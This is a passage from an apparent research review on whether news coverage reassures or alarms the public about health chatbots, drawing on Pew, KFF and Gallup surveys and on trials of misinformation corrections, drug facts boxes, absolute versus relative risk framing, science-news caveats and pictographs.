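These figures are not what we would expect if favourable coverage had steadily reassured the public, but they don't rule out reassurance, because trust might have fallen without the coverage. Much of the coverage may also not have reached the public. Burke-Garcia (2025), in *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information*, reports that large parts of the American public had barely heard of these tools. More fundamentally, the surveys measure trust and usefulness but not perceived risk, because none of them asked how likely or serious a harm would be.

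### Alarm about emotional support

The best evidence for the alarm prediction comes from Pew's June 2026 survey, in which Kikuchi and colleagues asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress.

| Use | More to hurt | More to help |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% |

About three in ten respondents were unsure about each use, but only 5% of people who used chatbots for health found the information unhelpful. People therefore seem most worried about the kind of use described in the stories of suicide and delusion. Kikuchi and colleagues mention those "high-profile cases" as background to the survey but did not ask whether respondents had read about them.

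The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because users judged the information they had received themselves, while the whole public judged the effect on other people. As with news and advertising, many people may think others are more easily influenced than themselves.

KFF's March 2026 poll allows a fairer comparison because KFF asked about trust in AI for physical and mental health in the same way. About a third of adults trusted it for physical health and 23% for mental health, a gap of roughly ten points. The gap was much smaller within each group, at 69% against 62% among people who had used AI for that purpose and 18% against 16% among those who had not. Most of the overall gap exists because fewer people use AI for mental health (16% against 29%), and non-users trust it less. If 29% had used it for mental health and trust within each group had stayed the same, overall trust would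 have been 0.29 × 62% + 0.71 × 16%, or about 29%, leaving a gap of only three or four points.

This calculation doesn't refute the alarm prediction, because frightening stories may be one reason fewer people use AI for mental health. KFF also asked about reliable information, whereas the worst stories concern people who became dependent on a chatbot or deluded while using it. Someone could trust a chatbot to list the symptoms of depression and still think that talking to it would be bad for a depressed person.

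Exposure to favourable posts has apparently not made young people more or less negative about chatbots than everyone else. Adults under 30 get health information from social media more than any other age group, and TikTok and Reddit posts about LLMs in health rarely contained warnings. In this age group, 49% thought that chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, compared with 39% of all adults. This gap is weak evidence against reassurance, because younger adults were also more likely to have an opinion. Among those who chose a side, people in both groups chose "hurt" over "help" by about two to one.

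We would also need to know what people thought before the stories appeared, since many may have always considered a machine a poor substitute for a friend. In KFF's 2024 poll, 23% said AI did more to hurt people looking for accurate health information, 21% said it did more to help them, and 55% were unsure. That question didn't cover loneliness or depression, and without an earlier survey that did, we can't tell whether the 2025 reports changed people's views.

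### How reliable the tools are

To say whether people underestimate the risk, we need to know how often chatbots mislead users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 1,298 British adults work through medical scenarios written by doctors, instead of using exam questions. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain (Reuters, 2026). Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other source they liked.

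EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that LLMs working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% on average. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people using the LLMs named relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, no better than the group that used other sources.

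Researchers at the University of Oxford give three reasons for the gap. Users often didn't know what information to provide, small changes in a question produced very different answers, and the answers often mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. The study is therefore hard to describe as evidence of over-reliance, because participants would score lower if they relied on the chatbot too little and ignored a correct suggestion, as well as if they relied on it too much and accepted a wrong one. The participants were also imagining somebody else's symptoms, and real patients may describe their own better or take more care over the answer.

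If people make no better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine, a story in which the chatbot improves their decisions exaggerates the benefit. But the chatbot may add little risk unless people use it instead of calling a doctor.

The study tested models from 2024, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. More medical knowledge alone might not help much, since the models already identified 94.9% of the conditions, but a newer chatbot that asked about missing symptoms might help a great deal. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out. Until they do, an article that presents the 44% as the success rate of today's chatbots may overstate the risk. An article from 2024 that reported only a model's exam results would have understated the risk.

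Tests of newer products are smaller and measure other things. The test in Houston's column and Gounder's test of the US government's chatbot, for example, didn't measure what patients did with the answers. The error rate also depends on which questions the testers choose, because trick questions produce more errors than typical use. The range of products also keeps growing. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* (2026) counted five technology companies that had launched dedicated consumer health tools so far in 2026.

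The surveys rarely ask people to judge a particular product. In Gallup's survey, 61% of recent users had consulted general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI built into web searches. Annenberg described the AI summaries that appear above search results. Someone who calls "AI" somewhat reliable may be thinking of a Google summary, but the most comparable measured error rate comes from a conversation with GPT-4o.

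One comparison nevertheless suggests that people underestimate the risk of failing to notice bad advice. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI. Bean and colleagues' participants struggled to do that. Shekar and colleagues tested the same ability more directly in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They asked 300 people to rate medical answers written by doctors or by an LLM, after physicians had sorted the LLM's answers by accuracy. People couldn't reliably tell which answers came from the LLM. They found even its low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' and were inclined to follow them. The LLM was older than today's chatbots, and the participants couldn't ask follow-up questions or look anything up.

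This is still indirect evidence of underestimation, because the people who expressed confidence in KFF's poll were not the ones who struggled in the experiments. To calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy, researchers would have to measure both in the same people using the same chatbot.

### What people who follow the news believe

If coverage reassures people, those who see more of it should have more favourable opinions. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveying a panel of American adults about AI twice in 2020. In news coverage of AI from that period, 55% of stories presented it as a means of social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, a source of uncontrollable dangers.

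People who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI between the two surveys than people who seldom followed it. The difference was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after the researchers controlled for earlier attitude, education, politics and several other characteristics. Because the news was mostly favourable, this fits the idea that people's opinions gradually move toward the more common frame.

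But Brewer and colleagues also asked people in the first survey to write down what came to mind when they thought about AI. Each step up the scale of technology news use raised the odds of mentioning progress by 27% and the odds of mentioning Pandora's box dangers by 34%. Followers of the news seem to have picked up more reasons on both sides. They could support AI more strongly without seeing it as safer, which is not what the affect heuristic predicts.

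Respondents as a whole were more negative than the news. Only 9% mentioned progress, while 13% mentioned danger. Another 11% brought up science fiction, mostly films with menacing machines.

An online survey of 738 people in China in November 2017 separated risk from benefit more clearly. People who followed AI through television and the messaging app WeChat saw greater benefits in it, while those who used newspapers saw smaller ones. However, use of any of the media did not predict how risky people thought AI was once the researchers controlled for its personal relevance and people's negative emotions about it. Media use could still have affected perceived risk through those emotions. Taken at face value, the results suggest that favourable coverage increases the perceived benefits of AI without changing its perceived risk.

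Neither survey concerned health chatbots, which hardly existed at the time. The closest figure for them comes from Pew's October 2025 survey, in which 61% of people who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes also got it from social media. The share among everyone else, calculated from Pew's other figures, is about 29%. People who use chatbots for health information are thus about twice as likely to also get it from social media, where coverage of chatbots was most favourable.

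The overlap between social media use and chatbot use could arise in at least three ways even if enthusiastic posts persuade nobody to try chatbots. People who already use chatbots may look for videos about them, and recommendation systems may then show them more. Young people tend to use both social media and chatbots, whatever the posts claim. People without a doctor may turn to both because they have no better option, and Pew found that uninsured people were more likely to use each.

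Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, so the news habits recorded in the first survey can't be the result of opinions formed later. But someone who is growing more interested in AI may follow technology news first and become more supportive later, even if the news has no effect. For example, an office worker whose employer has announced an AI project might do both. Researchers can adjust statistically only for characteristics they measured, and Brewer and colleagues didn't ask about employers' plans.

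Researchers also need to know what people saw. "Following technology news" can mean reading anything from phone reviews to reports of surveillance, and a single item can carry several frames. AP's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) opens with a 42-year-old Texan who asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about symptoms from her weight-loss injections, then reports Gallup's national figures. One reader may remember a satisfied user and another a national trend, but a survey would record the same exposure for both.

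### Experience, fluent answers, cost and conversation

Several other influences, most obviously personal experience, could explain people's beliefs about health chatbots at least as well as the coverage does. In addition to the contrast between users and non-users in KFF's poll, Pew found that 45% of frequent users considered chatbots' health information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. These differences are far larger than any effect of a news story described so far.

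Some of the difference must come from who chooses to use chatbots. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned than excited. KFF's trends allow a rough estimate of how much using chatbots could raise trust. Monthly use rose by 12 points. If every new user had moved from the non-users' level of trust (18%) to the users' level (69%), trust among all adults would have risen by 0.12 × 51, or about six points. If the new users already trusted AI, trust wouldn't have risen. The actual rise was about four points, which is compatible with either explanation given the margin of error.

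Experience can also falsely reassure people, because users often miss errors. In Gallup's survey, 11% of recent users reported that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, which excludes any unsafe advice they didn't notice.

The style of the answers may explain why mistakes go unnoticed. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 41% of users found chatbots' health information extremely or very easy to understand, but only 18% considered it highly accurate. Most users evidently don't treat clarity as proof of accuracy when a survey asks about the two separately. They may be less careful during a conversation, as Shekar and colleagues' participants were when judging individual answers.

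People may use a tool they don't much trust because seeing a doctor is too expensive or difficult. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29% and 38%. Gallup found a sharper contrast by income, with 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year turning to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. The difference by insurance status was smaller. Healthcare Dive reported that 11% of uninsured Americans often used AI for health information, compared with 7% of insured ones.

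Framing research is of little use for predicting what people with no doctor to call will do, since they may ask a chatbot regardless of what they have read about it. This helps explain Gallup's finding that a third of recent users distrusted AI's health information, although some of them may have been curious or have planned to check the answer.

Word of mouth is the hardest influence to assess, because none of the health surveys asked whether a friend or relative had recommended a chatbot. In Brewer and colleagues' panel, how often people talked about technology did not by itself predict a change in their support for AI, but it did in combination with what they watched and read. Among regular followers of technology news, people who often talked about technology ended up more supportive than those who never did, while among science fiction fans they ended up much less supportive. Conversation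 may therefore strengthen whatever ideas people bring to it, as the simulated chains of like-minded people in the triclosan study suggested. However, the combinations of conversation and media use explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in opinion.

### Omission, underestimation and over-reliance

None of the predictions applies directly to omission, because a text can leave out a harm whatever its readers believe. But Bean and colleagues' results change which omissions matter most. It now seems at least as important to explain that a chatbot with the right answer may fail to get it across to an ordinary user as to mention that chatbots sometimes invent facts. Zhou and colleagues' categories of risk covered over-reliance and false information, but an item could mention both without explaining this problem.

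More people expect harm than benefit from using chatbots for emotional support, and this is where the surveys best fit the alarm prediction. The public could still be underestimating the danger, or exaggerating it, because there is no agreed figure for how often chatbots harm lonely or depressed people. For ordinary medical questions, the surveys don't clearly support either the reassurance or the alarm prediction. The share of adults who trust chatbots has stayed at around three in ten, and most users describe the information as useful but not highly accurate, which seems a fair description of the chatbots that researchers have tested. The clearest sign of underestimation is people's confidence that they can spot false information, but no survey has linked that confidence to news coverage.

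The evidence on over-reliance doesn't support any one prediction over the others. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what AI told them. KFF found that 42% of people who used AI for physical health, and 58% of those who used it for mental health, did not follow up with a professional. Some of these people will have been right not to see a professional, since many minor illnesses don't need a doctor, and neither organisation checked what happened to them. More people may be acting on chatbots' advice than two years ago because more people use chatbots, even if no one sees less risk in each answer. Cost, access and personal experience explain this growth at least as well as favourable coverage does.

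The blame prediction remains almost untested. Stable trust is consistent with its claim that episodic stories don't change perceived risk, but also with many other explanations. The closest figure on regulation is from Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which reports that 67% of adults had little confidence in the government to regulate AI. This doesn't measure demand for rules, since someone may want strict rules on medical chatbots precisely because they expect the government to do nothing. The laws in Illinois and New York show that alarming individual cases don't prevent legislators from acting, although the prediction is weak anyway for cases that blame a company.

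A direct test would randomly assign people to different kinds of real coverage for several weeks. One group would see favourable stories about single users of a named chatbot, another would see stories about single users who came to harm, a third would see favourable thematic reports about the chatbot, and a fourth would read about something else. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 chatbot answers to a set of medical questions contained a dangerous error, and state what rules, if any, they wanted for such tools. Finally, they would use the same chatbot on scenarios like Bean and colleagues', so that researchers could compare each person's estimate with the measured error rate and see who followed the chatbot's bad advice.

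Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups at the usual significance threshold, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. With four groups, that means 1,600 people in all for an effect of 0.2 (400 per group) and 6,400 for an effect of 0.1 (1,600 per group). Researchers would also have to use the same version of the chatbot throughout, because an update halfway through could change the error rate more than any news story changes people's estimates of it.

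## What trials of corrections have found

A news story can mislead readers about a health chatbot's safety in three ways. It may make a false claim, such as that a regulator has approved the chatbot. It may leave out a harm, such as wrong doses for children. Or it may rely on an unrepresentative case, such as a patient whose rare disease the chatbot recognised, when most people with similar symptoms get no useful answer. Correcting one of these faults may not correct the others. Retracting a false claim doesn't tell readers about a harm the story left out, and if a story about an unrepresentative patient is true, there is no false claim to retract.

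Researchers also need a standard for success. Bodemer and Gaissmaier, in *Risk Communication in Health*, distinguish persuading people from informing them. A persuasive message succeeds if people change their behaviour, for example by attending a screening. An informative one succeeds if people know the relevant facts, whatever they then decide. Calibration, or how closely people's estimates match the measured risk, fits the aim of informing. A good correction improves calibration, whether that makes people more worried or less. Most trials of corrections haven't measured this, so they can't show whether a correction succeeded by that standard.

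### False claims and continued influence

People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after they have accepted that it was false, which psychologists call continued influence. Suppose a newspaper reports that a regulator has approved a chatbot for advice on drug doses, and prints a correction the next day. Readers may remember the correction but, when a friend asks whether the chatbot is safe, still answer as if somebody had checked it.

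One explanation, from *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, is that people build a mental model of how events fit together. A bare retraction leaves a gap in the model, and people may prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. In the example, the regulator's approval explained why a hospital had started using the chatbot. A better correction would give another reason, such as that the hospital was running a trial. Another explanation, from *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, is that people may take in a correction but fail to recall it when they need it.

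Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. On average, a small influence remained (r = −0.05, or a d of about 0.1 in magnitude). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the same source as the false claim. They worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. False claims in health news may well meet all three conditions, since respected outlets can repeat a press release for weeks before anyone objects.

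In a later meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín (2023) pooled studies of misinformation about science and found that corrections had an average effect close to zero. After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) object that this average combines two comparisons that point in opposite directions.

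Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. Those who never saw the claim average 20, those who saw it average 60, and those who saw both the claim and a correction average 40. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points higher than if people had never seen the claim. Chan and Albarracín counted the drop as positive and the remaining 20 points as negative, so this correction would score zero even though it removed half of the claim's effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet useless because someone who wanted to lose ten pounds lost only five.

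The table gives the averages for the two comparisons separately and together.

| Comparison | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Corrected people and people who saw only the false claim | 0.39 (Chan and Albarracín), 0.48 (Simmons) |
| Corrected people and people who never saw the claim | −0.39 (Simmons) |
| Both combined | 0.11 |

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) answer that they never said corrections had no effect, and that debunking a claim means showing that it is false, not merely weakening belief in it. They combined the comparisons partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also found signs of publication bias on each side, as studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing, and so do studies that found little continued influence. Combining the two sets produced a more symmetrical spread of results.

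The missing studies are a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. But the combined average doesn't become more informative just because two opposite biases happen to cancel out, and it would still score a half-successful correction as zero. The disagreement is about what the number means, not how to calculate it. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data but found discrepancies in further checks. Simmons advises against citing any of the averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much. Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim, but often only partly, and the exact size of the effect is less clear.

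### Backfire, forgetting and behaviour

A more serious worry is that a correction may backfire and strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. This could happen because a correction usually has to mention the false claim, and people may later find the claim familiar but forget that it was false. If so, the danger should be greatest for people who first encounter a claim in its correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports that corrections do not generally backfire in this situation. The researchers added a week's delay in a second experiment because a sense of familiarity lasts longer than memory for details.

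Larger bodies of evidence also give little sign that corrections backfire. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) describes five trials by Wood and Porter, with 10,100 participants, in which none of the 52 corrections backfired. Edzard Ernst's blog (2020) reports a meta-analysis of health corrections on social media that found a small to moderate benefit and no evidence of backfire. One exception is a vaccine study summarised by The Communication Initiative, in which researchers concluded that a correction can appear to work at first and backfire after a short delay. Researchers therefore have good reason to test people again a week later, though the finding is only a weak reason to leave a false claim uncorrected.

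A correction could also fail on social media without strengthening anyone's false beliefs. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026), a study of Japanese posts about vaccines on X, notes that corrections may circulate only among people who already agree with them, or that opponents may share them to attack them. Laboratory trials avoid both problems by showing participants the correction directly.

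The wording and layout of a correction seem to matter less than its content. According to the psychologists' consensus statement, corrections work best when they give a detailed reason why the claim is wrong. Corrections worked equally well whether they were rude, neutral or friendly, and whether they put the fact before or after the false claim. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

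Forgetting is a bigger problem for corrections than their format is. The consensus statement cites one study in which corrections were still partly effective after as long as two years, but people usually return to their earlier beliefs as they forget the correction or forget that its source was credible. The statement therefore recommends repeating corrections. A single notice at the foot of an article is unlikely to be enough for a claim that appeared in dozens of places.

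Corrections can also change beliefs without changing what people plan to do. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* cites a randomised trial by Nyhan and colleagues in which corrections reduced false beliefs about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to get vaccinated. That is at least a partial success if the goal is well-calibrated beliefs rather than persuasion, because people may have other reasons for their decision.

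Researchers have to test people on true claims as well as false ones, because a correction that reduces belief in a false claim can also lead people to another unsupported conclusion or make them distrust accurate information. For example, someone who learns that no regulator has approved a chatbot may decide that it must be dangerous, which doesn't follow. The consensus statement describes the problem of distrust for "prebunking", which warns people about misleading claims or tactics before they meet them. Some of these warnings slightly lowered trust in ambiguous but real news, although a recent meta-analysis found that people became better overall at telling true from false.

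### Missing harms and the drug facts box

American drug advertisements show that a text can mention harms and still leave readers badly informed about them. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that these advertisements always include side effects but often don't show which ones matter or how common they are. One for Abilify, an antipsychotic also prescribed for depression, listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among milder problems such as headache and nausea. In the trials that led to its approval for depression, 25% of patients on Abilify had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements that Schwartz and Woloshin examined gave any figures for how well the drug worked.

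One remedy is the drug facts box, a one-page summary built around a table comparing what happened to people who took a drug and people who didn't. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes the box for Lunesta, a sleeping pill. People who took it fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for those who took a sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer. The box is meant to help readers decide whether that benefit is worth the side effects.

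Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested the drug facts box in two randomised trials published in 2009. Wiencke explains in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that everyone saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names but real data. One group also received a facts box for each drug, while the control group received the usual small-print summary. The heartburn trial compared a stronger drug, "Maxtor", with a weaker one, "Amcid". The heart disease trial included a statin, "Concor". According to The Doctor Will See You Now, the heartburn trial had 231 participants and the heart disease trial had 219, all aged 35 to 70. Real Health gives the figures for drug choice.

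| Trial | Outcome | Facts box | Usual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Knew that Maxtor was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn | Chose Maxtor | 68% | 31% |
| Heart disease | Knew how much Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

These trials come much closer to measuring calibration than most research on corrections, because the researchers compared people's answers with the drugs' real effects. In the control group of the heart disease trial, 65% overestimated Concor's benefit by a factor of ten or more, while most people given the box estimated it correctly. The box made people better informed by lowering their estimates of the drug's benefit, without frightening them.

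The box also improved people's understanding of how common and how serious the side effects were. This result is the most relevant to coverage that omits harms, though it is less striking than the results for benefits. The box added figures on benefits, figures on harms and a comparison group all at once, so the trials can't show whether a list of harms with their frequencies would have worked as well by itself.

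Participants answered by post, so they could probably look at the box while they answered. This makes the trials a good test of whether people can use the box, but not of whether they would remember its contents a month later. Participants also didn't have to take either drug. Schwartz and Woloshin declared in 2013 that they had founded and held shares in a company, Informulary, so trials by other teams would be useful.

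Facts boxes have been less successful at changing intentions. In the vaccine study summarised by The Communication Initiative, boxes of facts and icons did less damage than other ways of correcting myths, but they didn't make people more willing to vaccinate. The two results are compatible because one team tested whether people understood the figures and the other tested whether they would act on them.

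Someone also has to choose which trials and outcomes go in the box. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook on how to do this, and revised it after seven FDA reviewers had tried it. The reviewers had detailed trial results to work from, which are required for every new drug in the United States, but a box can do little about harms that nobody has measured.

### Absolute risk, relative risk and a common denominator

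A true statement can easily lead people to overestimate a benefit tenfold. An advertisement for Lipitor, another statin, claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, 2.8% of people without the drug had a stroke, compared with 1.5% of people who took it. Schwartz and Woloshin give these figures, but their sentence swaps the two groups.

These two percentages are absolute risks, the chance of a stroke in each group. The difference between them, the absolute risk reduction, is 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 percentage points. The relative risk reduction is that difference as a share of the original risk, 1.3 ÷ 2.8 = 46%, or "nearly half". A reader who doesn't know the original risk has to guess it. One who guesses that a quarter of people have a stroke would expect Lipitor to prevent about 12 strokes per 100 people, roughly nine times the real number.

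A common denominator makes the figures easier to compare. Out of 1,000 people, 28 have a stroke without Lipitor and 15 have one with it. The drug prevents a stroke in 13 people, 15 have one despite taking it, and 972 would not have one either way.

Harms should be reported with the same denominator as benefits. Bodemer and Gaissmaier describe a press release for a European trial of prostate cancer screening, which announced that screening could reduce deaths by 20%. For every 1,410 men screened, one fewer died of prostate cancer, while 48 (3.4%) had unnecessary treatment that can cause incontinence and impotence. A journalist could accurately write that screening cuts deaths by 20% and leads to unnecessary treatment in 3.4% of men, but most readers would conclude that the benefits are larger. The comparison looks very different when both are given as numbers of men, 1 against 48. Bodemer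 and Gaissmaier use the term "mismatched framing" for giving the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute ones.

Journalists often can't find the absolute risk in a study's abstract. Of 222 articles in leading medical journals from 2003 and 2004, 150 left the underlying absolute risk out of the abstract. Among 202 German websites and newspaper reports on the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer, only 14 gave a correct estimate of how much it reduced the risk. Reports about chatbots can also mislead by omitting absolute risk. An update that "halves dangerous errors" might reduce them from 8 in 100 answers to 4, or from 2 in 10,000 to 1.

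Numbers generally convey a risk better than words do. Bodemer and Gaissmaier conclude that people usually misinterpret words like "probable" and "rare", because each reader has to supply a figure. One parent might take "rarely gives a wrong dose" to mean once in 20 answers and another once in 10,000. A reader who knows the rate is 1 in 200 can compare it with the alternatives.

But precise numbers don't guarantee an accurate impression. In the carjacking experiment, readers of two fatal cases overestimated deaths just as much when the article gave exact percentages. Breaking a total into parts can also change how people see a risk. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments on predictions that AI will take people's jobs. They compared statements such as "AI will replace 77% of human jobs, including service, manufacturing and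 agriculture" with versions that added a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%). With the sector figures, people thought the job losses less likely and AI less threatening.

The three figures add up to the same 77%, but Wu and colleagues argue that people average them instead of adding them. The effect occurred mainly among people who are comfortable with ambiguous information. Since nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, the experiments can't show which group judged the risk more accurately. The results suggest that an article listing a chatbot's errors by type could make the total seem smaller than it is, even if every figure is correct.

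### Corrective advertising

The FDA can ask a drug company to run a new advertisement correcting a misleading one. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, as these do. Researchers, including several from the FDA, have tested such advertisements for invented drugs.

Aikin, Betts and colleagues (2015), in *Correction of overstatement and omission in direct-to-consumer prescription drug advertising*, showed 1,057 people television advertisements for a fictitious asthma drug. The misleading advertisement exaggerated how well the drug worked and left out a risk. The corrective advertisement countered the exaggeration but was less successful in making up for the missing risk.

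This difference matters for coverage of chatbots, which probably omits harms more often than it states outright falsehoods. The study doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that viewers who remember a claim that the drug works unusually well can revise it when they hear that it was false. Viewers who never heard about a risk have to learn about it from scratch, in an advertisement that may seem to be about something else.

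A much larger experiment tested whether a corrective advertisement should look like the original and how soon it has to appear. In *Correction of misleading information in prescription drug television advertising*, Aikin, Southwell and colleagues (2017) showed 6,454 overweight or obese American adults an advertisement that overstated the effect of a fictitious weight-loss drug, suggested it for too many people and omitted important risks. The researchers then used a four-by-four design to vary the correction's similarity to the original and the delay before it, with about 400 people for each combination.

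The corrections changed how effective, beneficial and risky people thought the drug was, and made them less inclined to consider it or look into it. Visual similarity made no apparent difference. The delay also mattered little, except that a later correction improved people's memory of the drug's benefits and risks more. In Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, by contrast, corrections became less effective with time. But that analysis covered many kinds of claims, and a single advertisement for an unknown drug probably leaves a weaker impression than a story people have discussed with friends. Aikin and colleagues found that the misleading advertisement's own effects also tended to fade.

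It is hard to tell from these experiments whether people's views of the drug became more accurate. Lower interest in the drug would be an improvement if people had overestimated its value, but some viewers may have overcorrected and dismissed a drug that could help them. This would be easier to check with an invented drug than a real one, because the researchers could set the true rates of benefits and side effects.

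### Cautions in science news

Journalists can also add a caution, such as "further research is needed", before a story needs correcting. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments that tested whether such phrases bore or confuse readers, as some writers fear. People read news reports with and without cautions. They judged the researchers to be more cautious when a report included one, but found the report just as interesting and easy to understand.

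Readers therefore notice cautions, and journalists lose nothing by including them. But a reader can recognise that scientists are being careful without changing their own estimate of a risk. The trials of spin come closer to testing whether cautions change that estimate, but the stories were also changed in other ways, so the trials can't isolate the effect of the cautions.

Press officers seem to have considerable influence over whether cautions reach the news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories. When a press release contained a caution about cause and effect, the odds that the news also contained one were 9.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 15.2). For cautions about advice to readers, the odds were 9.6 times as high (4.1 to 24.3). If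 5% of stories include a caution when the press release has none, an odds ratio of 9.5 means that about a third include one when the press release does. Journalists were no less likely to cover a study when its press release was cautious.

The data can't show that the press releases caused the difference, because obvious weaknesses in a study may make both press officers and journalists careful. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with real press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. They tested two changes: matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, and adding an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause. In Medical Xpress (2019), the team acknowledges that most of their findings still came from observational analyses. They also couldn't show how more careful news would affect public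 health.

Cautions may make people less likely to share a post on social media, an effect that doesn't appear in these studies. An analysis of more than two million posts about scientific findings found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often, and an experiment produced the same result. People may find a cautious article interesting and still prefer to share a more confident one. Bott and colleagues gave participants the article to read, but on TikTok or Reddit a cautious post may reach fewer people.

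A general caution also does little to calibrate readers' judgement because it omits the size of the uncertainty. "The chatbot can make mistakes" is true whether it gets one in 10 answers wrong or one in 10,000. Readers who underestimate the error rate may still worry too little after reading the caution, and those who overestimate the rate may worry even more.

### Unrepresentative cases and pictographs

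An atypical success story needs a different remedy because it may contain no errors and may even mention the main risks. Readers need to know how the case compares with all the others. A pictograph, or icon array, is meant to make that comparison as easy to see as the case itself. It is a grid of symbols, usually 100 or 1,000, in which the coloured ones represent people who had a particular outcome.

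In *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions* (2005), Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel tested pictographs as a way to reduce the influence of patient testimonials. Participants imagined having angina (chest pain caused by narrowed arteries) and chose between two treatments. They saw each treatment's success rate and read testimonials from patients, but the mix of good and bad testimonials didn't always match the success rates. Unrepresentative testimonials influenced choices less when a pictograph displayed the outcomes.

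Betsch and colleagues' vaccine experiment suggests that this protection is limited, because the message-board posts strongly influenced students' risk ratings even though every student had seen a pictograph of the statistic. Pictographs may therefore be better at correcting people's estimates of how often a harm occurs than at changing how they feel about it.

Giving both sides of an argument is a less direct remedy, and it may not offset the effect of a vivid case. Graham Dixon's research on two-sided risk stories suggests that a case of harm can raise perceived risk by making readers feel worse, even when the article also includes the arguments that the risk is low. Balanced coverage of a chatbot's benefits and dangers might similarly sway readers toward one side if only that side describes a patient.

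Pictographs can make a risk seem smaller as well as larger. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, describe an earlier experiment in which people became much less concerned about a COVID-19 vaccine after seeing its risk of serious side effects shown as one dot among a million. Because the harm is so rare, this probably brought their concern closer to the actual risk. The paper also gives the risk as about 0.000001%, but that is one in 100 million. Even specialists can easily get tiny percentages wrong, and a count out of a million makes such mistakes easier to spot.

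The same effect is harmful when people already underestimate a risk. A few days before Thanksgiving in 2020, Fansher and colleagues showed Americans different kinds of information about the risk of catching COVID-19 at a holiday dinner. That risk grows with each additional guest. An ordinary static chart made people *less* concerned. A "narrative visualisation", which explained step by step how the small risks from each guest added up, counteracted this.

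In a second study, the step-by-step version raised concern about large risks because people felt they understood the data better and so trusted them more. Anecdotes did not significantly improve understanding. A chart with two coloured symbols in 100 could likewise falsely reassure regular users of a chatbot, because its errors accumulate.

Fansher and colleagues wanted to raise concern because people, on average, underestimate accumulating risks. But they cite research suggesting that one group severely underestimates these risks while another slightly overestimates them. A message that makes everyone more worried would help the first group but mislead the second, so researchers need to measure each person's estimate before and after the correction.

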